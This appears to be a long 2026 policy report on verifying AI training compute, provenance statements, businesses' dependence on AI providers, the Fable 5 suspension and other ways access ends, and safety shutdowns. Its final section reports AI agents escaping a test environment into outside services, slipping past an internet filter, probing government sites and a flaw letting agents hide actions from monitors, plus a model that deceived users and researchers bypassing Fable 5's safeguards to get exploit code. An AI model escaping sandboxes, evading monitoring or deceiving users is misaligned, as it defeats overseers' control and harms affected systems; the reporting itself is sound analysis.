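A data centre with 2,000 H100s has 4.32 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If the verifier can account for 4.1 million of them, 220,000 remain. Even at the chips' theoretical peak, those hours could supply only about 8 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the 10²⁵ threshold. However, 13 sites with as much unexplained time could together reach it. The calculation also covers only data centres that the verifier knows about.

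A verifier needs reliable evidence of what went in and out of the chips before it can rerun a developer's work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all of a cluster's traffic for this purpose. The developer would also have to trust the place where the verifier reruns the work, since the job includes the developer's data and weights. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order" for rival governments.

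### Signed records of a training run

Attestation can cover software as well as a chip's identity. Some chips, including the H100, can run a job inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the hardware that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The hardware computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program, and signs it with the chip's built-in key. A regulator who knows the approved program's hash can confirm that a genuine chip loaded that program, without seeing the data.

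Companies already sell inference services that let customers verify what is running. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that publishes a list of the approved model, software and system instructions for customers to check against. But *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that Google and Amazon, which sell secure computing environments, do not offer this protection through Vertex AI and Bedrock, their main services for using hosted models.

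Training is harder because it involves many chips. In April 2026 Ansari, relying on an earlier paper, wrote that the secure mode on AI chips did not yet work across several chips, though Nvidia had indicated that its next generation would support this. Researchers have also repeatedly broken the secure environments in ordinary processors.

Other records tie a finished model to the job that made it. In *AIBoMGen* (2026), a prototype platform runs the training job itself and issues a signed "bill of materials" containing hashes of the training inputs and the finished model. Anyone with the model can check that it matches the record. The record is only as trustworthy as the platform, so this approach would work better with a compute provider running the platform for its customers than with a developer running it for its own models.

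*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) addresses the opposite worry, that the company doing the training will cheat its client. Its system, AFTUNE, records the model's state at intervals during training and sends the client hashes of those states. Afterwards, the client picks any stretch of the training to check. The trainer cannot rewrite the records without changing the hashes, and does not know beforehand which stretch the client will choose.

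In proof-of-learning, a similar method, the developer saves copies of the model's weights during training and records which data it used between them. A verifier then repeats a few short stretches of the training to see whether they lead from one copy to the next. The researcher Yonadav Shavit has proposed having the chips' built-in software save the copies, so that inspectors could compare a sample of chips with the developer's account.

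A complete set of these records could show that a particular program, run on particular data, produced a particular set of weights on genuine chips, but not that the chips reached the data centre legally or that the data came from where the developer claimed.

Ansari rated most of the methods in the table below, and Avellar and Grunewald rated provisioning audits. *AIBoMGen* describes the stage that the signed bill of materials has reached.

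| Method | What it can show | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Billing and allocation records | Chip-hours each customer had | Deployable now |
| Provisioning audits | Operations supplied to each customer | Novel, possible within about a year |
| Workload classification | Whether chips were probably training | Deployable with honest customers, near-term with dishonest ones |
| Signed bill of materials | Which job produced a model | Proof of concept |
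| Workload attestation on AI chips | Which program ran | Needs research for use by regulators |
| Metering built into the chip | Operations each chip performed | Needs research |
| Proof-of-learning | That the claimed training took place | Needs research |

Metering is difficult even though H100s already contain counters that track operations. Engineers designed those counters to find faults, and an operator can reach them through the chip's firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Experts who advised the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagreed even more about hardware that rival states could trust. Optimists expected it to cost tens of millions of dollars and take two years, while pessimists thought it impossible.

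### What the law makes developers disclose

The AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model it covers to keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request. According to Erben and colleagues, the documentation must include the computational resources used in training (for example, the number of operations), the training time, other relevant details of the training, and known or estimated energy consumption. The developer does not have to publish these figures.

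A developer whose model passes 10²⁵, or will pass it, must also notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing. The notification must give the estimated compute and how it was calculated, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Erben and colleagues think developers should notify the Commission when they commit the chips, a few days to two weeks before training starts, because developers plan large runs in detail.

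These duties have applied since August 2025, although providers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand information, order a model's recall and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer can fill in the listed items without naming its compute provider or saying where the hardware came from. "Other relevant details" might cover that information, and the Commission could ask a particular developer for it.

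The main American state laws require less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. It requires them to publish basic facts about each new model and, if they are large enough, their plans for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold. As first passed, both laws used compute to decide which developers to cover, but neither required developers to disclose how much compute they used, where the chips came from or who provided the compute.

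President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, required companies to report the existence and location of any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100s. Ansari found that the EU, US and UK approaches all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical means of checking them.

### A compute provenance statement

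A model could come with a statement of the compute used to develop it, much as a food label gives a country of origin. No law or common standard defines such a statement. The example below is for an invented developer, Northlight, that trained its model on the 1,000 H100s from the earlier calculation.

| Field | Northlight's entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Hash of the finished weights; no earlier model used | Signed training record |
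| Chips | 1,000 H100s, with serial numbers in a confidential annex | Provider's inventory, attestation and, if one exists, a chip registry |
| Legal basis | Export licence or exception for each batch | Supplier's documents |
| Site | One data centre in Finland | Location check or inspection |
| Provider | Names of the compute provider and the building's operator | Rental contract |
| Dates | 1 March to 29 May 2026 | Allocation logs |
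| Amount | 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations, accurate to within 30 per cent | Bill for 2.16 million chip-hours, utilisation logs and a check against weights and tokens |
| Left out | Failed runs, evaluations and any parent models | List of jobs |

The statement should also record whether each entry rests on the developer's claim, the provider's confirmation or an auditor's check, because these give very different levels of assurance. In 2026 providers could confirm most entries. The link between the weights and the job would be the hardest to confirm, since a dishonest developer could attach the records of a lawful run in Finland to a model that it trained on smuggled chips. The hash proves only that the statement refers to those weights. To connect them to the Finnish chips, the provider would have to run the job on a platform like *AIBoMGen*'s or let a verifier repeat parts of it.

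### A second firm fine-tunes the model

Merlion, the fictional Singaporean start-up, now fine-tunes Northlight's model, which means training it further on a narrower set of data. It rents 400 H100s in Johor for 30 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, that adds about 4.1 × 10²³ operations.

Merlion's statement needs two parts. The first covers its own work and can draw on its contract and bills, which should show 288,000 chip-hours. The second covers everything earlier, for which Merlion can only cite Northlight's statement and give the hash of the weights it started from. If the hashes match, a customer can trace the statements back to Finland. The combined total is about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, but Merlion can vouch for only an eighth of it.

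Some of Merlion's own entries may be weak. It may not know who owns the chips if it rented through a reseller, or where its job ran if the provider moved it between linked sites to balance load. Only the provider can supply the serial numbers. Because the provider may not keep detailed logs for long, Merlion should ask for a signed record of the chips and sites when it signs the contract.

The amounts also determine Merlion's legal position in Europe. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a company that modifies a model becomes a new provider, the Act's term for the company legally responsible for a model, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Merlion used about 13 per cent, so it does not become a new provider.

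That answer depends on Merlion knowing Northlight's total. If Merlion does not know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission sets the limit at a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. Northlight's model is an ordinary one, so the limit drops from about 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²². Merlion exceeds that by a factor of twelve, so Northlight's failure to disclose its total would make Merlion a provider. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, Merlion's paperwork would then cover only the compute and data it added, so even full compliance would leave out Northlight's chips.

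### Trade secrets

Developers have reason to keep these details private, because a rival who knows the number of chips, the dates and the utilisation can work out roughly what a model cost and how efficiently the developer trains. Erben and colleagues found in 2025 that, among the developers of recent reasoning models, only the Chinese company DeepSeek had given details of its training methods or how it divided its compute.

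Most readers of a provenance statement need much less than the full version. If Northlight published only that it had used at least 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, for instance, Merlion would know that a modification using less than 5 × 10²³ was under a third of Northlight's total. Northlight would reveal little, since anyone who knows the model's size can make a similar guess.

Serial numbers, job lists and utilisation logs could go only to a regulator or auditor. Northlight could publish a hash of the complete statement on the day it releases the model and hand over the statement itself only if there is an investigation. The hash would not reveal the statement's contents, but Northlight could not change the statement later without being caught. Confidential computing might let a regulator run an agreed check on the records and see only the result, though the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that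 it may not withstand attacks by some states.

Developers have a weaker case for hiding the name of their compute provider. Providers often advertise their large customers, and the name reveals little about how a developer trains its models. A business that builds on a model could use the name to learn whose decisions and which country's laws the model depends on. A developer that rented from a company like Megaspeed would have the most to lose from publishing the name, which is a good reason to require disclosure.

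## Dependence on outside providers and how access is lost

If Northlight names its compute provider, a business that uses its model can identify one of the companies that could stop the service. There are usually several others, and the business may have no contract with most of them. The easiest way to find them is to follow a request from the person who types it to the chips that process it.

### What one hospital assistant needs

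Doctors at a hypothetical hospital in Ireland use an AI assistant to search clinical guidelines and draft discharge letters. The hospital bought it from a vendor, a small software company in Dublin. When a doctor asks for a letter, the vendor's application checks her login with an outside identity service, fetches the patient's details from the hospital's record system, and sends them to a model that an American developer runs on a cloud company's servers. The application itself runs in a cloud region, a group of data centres in one area that a cloud company operates as a unit.

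| Layer | What the hospital needs | Who controls it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and buildings | Electricity and cooling for the data centre | The grid and the building's operator | Generators take over, and the chips stop when fuel runs out |
| Chips | Working AI chips with spare capacity | The cloud company, or a firm that leases it chips | Answers slow down, then requests fail |
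| Cloud region | Servers and storage for the application | The cloud company | The application stops, even if the model still works |
| Hosted model | The version that the vendor tested | The developer | The vendor has to switch models and test again |
| Identity service | Login checks for staff and software | A company such as Microsoft or Okta | Nobody can log in, though everything else works |
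| Software licences | The application and its link to patient records | The vendor and the maker of the record system | The assistant stops, or can't see patients' details |
| Network | A connection to all of the above | Telecoms companies | The hospital is cut off |

The hospital probably has contracts for the application, the record system, the logins and its own internet connection. It has none with the model's developer or the owner of the chips, and the vendor may not know who owns the chips either. In December 2026, Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relayed a TechCrunch report that Anthropic, which develops Claude, was paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for data-centre capacity. SpaceX also sells Grok, a rival to Claude. If the report is right, an Irish hospital that uses Claude may depend on a competitor of Anthropic without knowing it.

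Several reliable layers can add up to a fairly unreliable service. Suppose that each of the seven works 99.9 per cent of the time, which means about nine hours of failure a year, and that they fail independently. The assistant works only when all seven do:

0.999⁷ ≈ 0.993, or about 61 hours of failure a year.

If the vendor arranges a second model from another developer, the total falls only to about 52 hours, because the other six layers are no more reliable than before. In practice, layers often fail together. For example, the second model may run in the same cloud region as the first, so one fault stops both.

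### How few suppliers there are

Amazon had 29 per cent of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft had 20 per cent and Google had 13 per cent, according to Synergy Research Group. Together that is a little over three-fifths. Early in 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's chips supplied somewhat more than 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and that Google's and Amazon's own chips made up much of the rest. TSMC, which makes the AI chips of all three companies, took about 70 per cent of all foundry revenue in 2025, according to the market researcher TrendForce. These figures are about a year old, but the leaders' shares have been changing by only a few percentage points a year.

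If a chip designer such as Nvidia stopped selling new chips, the hospital would be affected slowly, because the chips already in its racks would keep working. Losing a cloud region or a hosted model would affect it within seconds.

The three big cloud companies also resell other developers' models, which makes the choice of suppliers look wider than it is. A vendor can get Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft as well as from Anthropic. If one seller has a fault, the vendor can switch to another, but if the model itself is withdrawn, the vendor can't get it from any of them.

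### Nine ways that access ends

| Cause | Who decides | On what authority | Notice, with an example | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government order or sanction | A government | Export-control or sanctions law | About 90 minutes (Claude Fable 5, 2026) | A licence application, then the courts |
| Provider's terms | The provider | Its contract | None (Anthropic's ownership rule, 2025) | The provider's own review, then the courts |
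| Commercial rivalry | The provider | A contractual right to cut capacity | Under five days (Windsurf, 2025) | Negotiation, or a slow competition case |
| Change of ownership | The provider | A change-of-control clause | 76 days (Cursor, 2026) | Negotiation |
| Model retirement | The developer | Its published policy | Six months (GPT-5, 2026) | None |
| Shortage | The provider, or a firm that leases it chips | Usage limits, or a notice clause in the lease | 90 days (Reflection's lease, 2026) | Pay more or go elsewhere |
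| Insolvency | An administrator or liquidator | Insolvency law | Days (2e2, 2013) | A claim as a creditor |
| Outage | Nobody | None | None (Amazon, 2025) | A partial refund |
| Physical attack | The attacker | None | None (Gulf data centres, 2026) | Insurance, if it covers war |

Customers often lose access for more than one reason. A provider that objects to a customer's new owner may also compete with that owner, and outsiders have to guess which reason mattered more. Developers also pause their own models for safety reasons, which raises different questions.

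### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, he wrote that "until further notice" the company needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own staff. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

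Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everybody. An American hospital therefore lost Fable 5 along with the Irish hospital, though the order did not cover its American staff. With better identity checks, Anthropic could have cut off only its foreign customers, which would have reduced the total harm but not helped the Irish hospital.

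Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends to tell one company that it needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

#### The legal argument

According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited both a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

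The main objection to the order is that Anthropic's customers never receive the model, because its weights stay on the company's servers. The order therefore departed from BIS's long-standing advice on remote use. Section 744.24 departed from that advice for rented chips five months later.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal basis plausible and offered a way around the objection. Export law defines "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled goods, so a model's answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might itself be a controlled export. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review replied that the letter restricted the models rather than particular answers, and did not name any controlled goods that the answers would help make. It added that Commerce might be targeting answers that did not yet exist, and BIS has said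 that potential access does not count as a release.

The reply seems the stronger argument against an order this broad, because a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence is a weak basis for cutting off a hospital in Ireland. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The government may have avoided a ruling by lifting the order within three weeks.

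#### What set it off

Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the restrictions, so the public accounts come mostly from people with an interest in the outcome. All sides agree that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and provides some of its compute, had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted it to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code demonstrating an exploit.

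David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, said this made a cyberweapon usable. He said that officials first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it refused. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials presented only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic may have known for some time that officials were worried and still have had only 90 minutes' notice of the order.

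Anthropic later tested the technique on other models. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious reason to play down the problem, but anyone with access to the other models and the Amazon report could repeat the test. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

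Another possible cause is that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to a single-source report mentioned in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026). Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company. If this was the real concern, the tests on other models would not address it.

#### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic's direct customers got Fable 5 back the next day, but those who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer.

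The service was slightly different when it returned. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also increased the number of harmless coding requests that were stopped and passed to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A vendor that had tested its product on Fable 5 in early June would have had reason to test it again in July.

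Customers still have no protection against a repeat. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

Anthropic's other models stayed online throughout, so most customers could switch to Opus 4.8. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned them to check their data rules, promises to clients and testing requirements first. It also said that businesses whose software automatically adopted the latest model might be especially affected. Some could have been relying on Fable 5 three days after its release without choosing it.

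The government has also limited access to a model before its release, asking OpenAI that June to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

### Sanctions and the International Criminal Court

A government can also sanction a person and leave the provider to decide which services it must withdraw. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. Sanctions generally forbid American companies to serve the people they target. That May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

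Microsoft said that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. The two accounts are compatible if the court kept its services while only the official was disconnected. Neither Microsoft nor the court has published enough to show which of them decided to disconnect him, or whether they decided together.

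Who made the decision matters to other institutions too. If Microsoft did, any institution with a sanctioned employee has to worry about how cautious its provider's lawyers are. If the court did, it may have acted to protect the rest of its services. German press reports that autumn said the court planned to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source alternative, so it evidently considered the risk serious.

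### Terms, rivals and new owners

Providers can exclude customers without any government order. In September 2025 Anthropic changed its terms to bar companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in places where it does not sell its models, such as China. The rule applies wherever the customer operates. It resembles the 50 per cent rule that BIS introduced later that month, but a company that loses access to Claude under Anthropic's rule cannot apply to anyone for a licence. Anthropic said it was acting for legal, regulatory and security reasons. It also has a commercial interest in keeping rivals from using Claude to improve their own models.

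#### Windsurf

In June 2025 the chief executive of Windsurf, maker of a coding tool, said Anthropic had cut off nearly all the Claude 3 capacity it sold Windsurf directly, with less than five days' notice. At the time, the press was reporting that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of compute and wanted to keep it for long-term customers.

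Windsurf's users could still connect the tool to their own Anthropic accounts, but this was less convenient and could cost them more. Windsurf had lost most of its supply because of OpenAI's planned purchase, which fell through the next month.

#### Cursor

OpenAI gave much longer notice in a similar case. Cursor, another coding tool, let developers choose among several companies' models. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026, and on 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November, 76 days later. It would not supply new models in the meantime.

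In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI explained that its contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of control, and that 12 November was the latest date the contract allowed. Its reason was that it could not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms of service. It said that after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company broke a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that another of his companies, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI now belong to SpaceX.

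Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, said the company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He said OpenAI's models made up about 5 per cent of user traffic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). Truell had reason to make the loss sound small, but even 5 per cent could be a lot of developers. They could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own accounts, according to *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) by IDC, a market research firm. IDC also described OpenAI's withdrawal as a competitive move, because OpenAI sells a rival coding tool, Codex.

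The cut-off did not happen. On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new cut-off date. On 2 December the two companies announced a deal that kept OpenAI's models in the product, by then renamed Grok Build, and added OpenAI's most advanced model, Astra. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their output. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

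The outcome fits both explanations of the original decision. The new protections may have satisfied OpenAI if it was worried about misuse, or SpaceX may have offered something it wanted if it was mainly competing. According to Clubic, TechCrunch speculated that OpenAI needed revenue before it sold shares to the public, and that SpaceX hoped to win it as a data-centre customer. The companies have not confirmed either suggestion.

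Developers who spent the autumn moving their work to other models may have wasted some of that effort, while those who ignored the notice lost nothing. Ignoring such notices is still unwise, since Windsurf's customers had less than a week to react to one that was carried out. They also had little legal protection. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026), European rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who choose to leave a provider but not those whose provider cuts them off.

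### Retired models

Developers stop hosting old models to free up chips for newer ones. On 11 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3 and several related models on 11 December. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), requests to these models after that date will return an error. Customers' fine-tuned versions shut down the same day, so a vendor that had fine-tuned GPT-5 on medical letters would have to repeat that work on another model.

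Google, by contrast, has redirected requests for two Gemini 2.5 models to newer ones since 1 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). The customer's software keeps running, but the answers, speed and price can change. This is probably better than an error for a shop's chatbot, but it may be worse for a hospital, where doctors could receive letters written by a model that nobody there had tested, without any sign that something had changed.

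A replacement can also cost much more. OpenAI recommends replacing GPT-5 mini with GPT-6.1 Terra, whose price is four times as high for the text a customer sends in and 2.5 times as high for the text the model writes back. TecAdmin suggests trying the cheaper GPT-6 Luna for simple work such as sorting documents. Some settings also differ, so software that sets GPT-5's reasoning to "minimal" has to use another value with the replacement.

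Six months is long enough to test a replacement if the customer starts early, but the recommended replacement can change. In mid-November TecAdmin listed GPT-6.1 Sol as the successor to GPT-5, and by early December OpenAI recommended GPT-6.2 Sol instead. A hospital that needs two months to approve a model could easily finish after the developer has stopped recommending it.

Anthropic gives some models a date before which it will not retire them. This helps customers plan but does not commit Anthropic to a final retirement date. Amazon and Google set their own schedules for the Claude models they resell, so a model's retirement date can depend on where the vendor bought access.

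### Shortage and short leases

When chips are scarce, a provider can lower its customers' usage limits, raise its prices or serve some customers first. It need not announce this publicly, and customers may see only slower answers and more errors. As Kaplan's comments on Windsurf suggest, a shortage can also determine which customer a provider drops when it has other reasons to drop one.

A provider's own supply of chips may be insecure. Reflection, a start-up that develops open models, agreed in June 2026 to pay SpaceX's AI business $150 million a month for chips until the end of 2029, or $6.3 billion over 42 months. But Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that either company can leave on 90 days' notice after the first three months. Reflection can therefore count on its chips for only about three months at a time. BIS gave data centres the same amount of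 time to obtain licences for their existing Chinese customers.

Notice periods tend to get shorter as they pass down a chain of companies. Suppose a developer has 90 days to leave its data centre. It spends 45 days looking for other chips before it tells customers that it may have to close a model. One customer, a software vendor, spends another 30 days testing alternatives before it tells a hospital that uses its product, which leaves the hospital 15 days. Each company may have given all the notice its contract required.

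### Insolvency

When a provider becomes insolvent, its administrator or liquidator decides whether to keep its machines running. That person must act for the creditors as a whole, and paying for electricity to run a loss-making service reduces what they get back. In 2013 the administrators of 2e2, a British IT company, asked its data-centre customers for nearly £1 million to keep the facilities running. Customers had to pay or risk losing access to their own data.

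With AI services, a hospital that still has its data may not have the model. If the developer becomes insolvent, the administrator will want to sell the model's weights because they are valuable, and the buyer may not want to continue the old service. Even if the hospital had a contractual right to a copy of the weights, it would need chips and specialist staff to run the model.

### Outages and attacks

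On 20 October 2025 a fault in Amazon's cloud region in northern Virginia disrupted many websites and apps around the world, including banks and messaging services. Amazon traced it to an automated system that manages the internet addresses of one of its databases. Two of the system's processes interfered with each other and left the database without an address, so other services could not find it. Amazon fixed this within about three hours, but the failure had spread, and the region took roughly 15 hours to return to normal.

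The fault also affected customers elsewhere. Amazon warned that global functions relying on Virginia might have problems, including updates to the service that controls logins and permissions. An application in Dublin could keep running normally while its administrators had trouble changing who could use it. A hospital that asked its vendor only where the servers were would not have learned about this dependence on Virginia.

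Cloud companies protect customers against local faults by dividing each region into zones with separate buildings and power supplies, so that work can move if one zone fails. In early March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones hit two of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from fighting the fires, and advised customers in the area to move their work to other regions.

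The attack affected two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, which this design does not handle well. A fire or a failed transformer rarely hits two zones on the same day, but an attacker can target both. Customers could protect themselves by keeping copies in another country, unless the law required them to keep the data in their own. Such a law would have protected a hospital's data from foreign courts but left it exposed to the drones.

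### What notice and remedy were worth

Many contracts did not provide for an event like the suspension of Fable 5. Spencer Fane explains that agreements typically refund part of the fee for a short outage and may let the customer leave after a long failure. An 18-day suspension by government order fits neither case, and the provider can argue that it was not at fault.

Even a full refund may cover little of the loss. Suppose the Irish hospital pays €5,000 a month for its assistant, which drafts 200 letters a day and saves doctors ten minutes on each. Without it, doctors would spend about 33 more hours a day writing letters, or roughly 630 hours over the 19 days Fable 5 was unavailable. At €60 an hour, the loss is about €38,000, while the refund could not exceed the fee for those 19 days, about €3,200.

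The value of notice depends on how long the customer needs to switch models. If the hospital takes 60 days to approve a new model, the 76 days that OpenAI offered Cursor would have been just enough, and a six-month retirement notice would be ample. Windsurf's five days would have helped the hospital little more than Anthropic's 90 minutes, unless it had already tested a substitute.

The customers that won their access back could bargain. SpaceX could offer OpenAI a commercial deal, and Anthropic could offer the government a new classifier and early access to its next models. The businesses that depended on Fable 5 had no part in those talks, and Lutnick imposed and lifted the controls without consulting them. Their main legal route was a lawsuit like Legion LegalTech's, but a hospital has little reason to sue when the model may be back before the first hearing.

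## Shutting compute down for safety

Lutnick's order cut off hospitals that had done nothing wrong, but he meant it to stop a model that officials considered dangerous. If a model were helping someone attack a power grid, every hour of notice before a shutdown would add to the damage. Governments, compute providers and developers therefore have reason to want a fast way to stop AI systems, and each can stop different things.

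### What each of them can switch off

| What stops | Who can stop it | How | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account | The developer or compute provider | Blocks the login | The model, for everybody else |
| One ability of a model | The developer | Screens out certain requests, or removes the model's tools | The rest of the model |
| A hosted model | The developer | Stops answering requests | Any copy of the weights held elsewhere |
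| A training run or a cluster | The developer or provider | Ends the job, or cuts the network or power to the racks | Work on other clusters |
| A site | The building's operator | Cuts the power | Every other site |
| A chip | Whoever holds it | Unplugs it | Every other chip |

Because governments don't control any of these switches directly, they have to order a company to act, as the United States did in June 2026, or send officers to the building.

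Switching off compute doesn't destroy a model, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run it again on other chips. A shutdown works best when the weights are held in only a few well-guarded data centres, and does almost nothing if the developer has published them.

### How OpenAI stopped its own models

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face and four other services (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company immediately stopped its leading models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then decided job by job what could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks well, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to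 release.

OpenAI also set a rule that when its monitoring system alerts staff to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it covers.

The next emergency came on 20 September. OpenAI was training an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, to find information in a stored copy of the web. The agent found a gap in the internet filter and reached a public chatbot. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, it asked a simple question about France and then sent 18 requests for help with its task. The automatic shut-off failed, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert. If the August rule applied, they took five times as long as it allowed.

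OpenAI decided not to resume training that model. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)". OpenAI's report gives the chatbot incident as the reason. Condon (2026) noted in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the announcement also came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer.

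The phrase about tool use probably didn't cover customers' assistants that look up records or edit files, though its literal wording could have included them. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as restarting reinforcement learning and "internal inference", which suggests that it had paused only its own use of the models. Neither that article nor The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) mentions customers losing a service. Work on customer-facing products had also continued through the summer pause, according to Fortune.

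In late September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on tests of whether a model follows people's wishes and had deceived users more often (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries*, 2026). Customers lost a model they might have had, but the cancellation couldn't do much harm to customers such as hospitals because they had never used the model.

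OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, which it counted as 11 days after the incident. It had announced the wider pause around 25 September, so that pause may have lasted only about six days.

Before restarting training, OpenAI had AI agents attack its research systems. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and now intends to train its leading models without internet access until it has adequate safeguards.

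Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

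The September pause was fast and fairly narrow, and it seems not to have affected customers. But OpenAI itself decided when to stop, what to include and what counted as safe enough to restart, while each day of the pause set its research back against its rivals'. Condon reports that OpenAI expects to pause again. A company under more financial pressure might set an easier test for restarting, and regulators might not know.

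### Compute providers as enforcers

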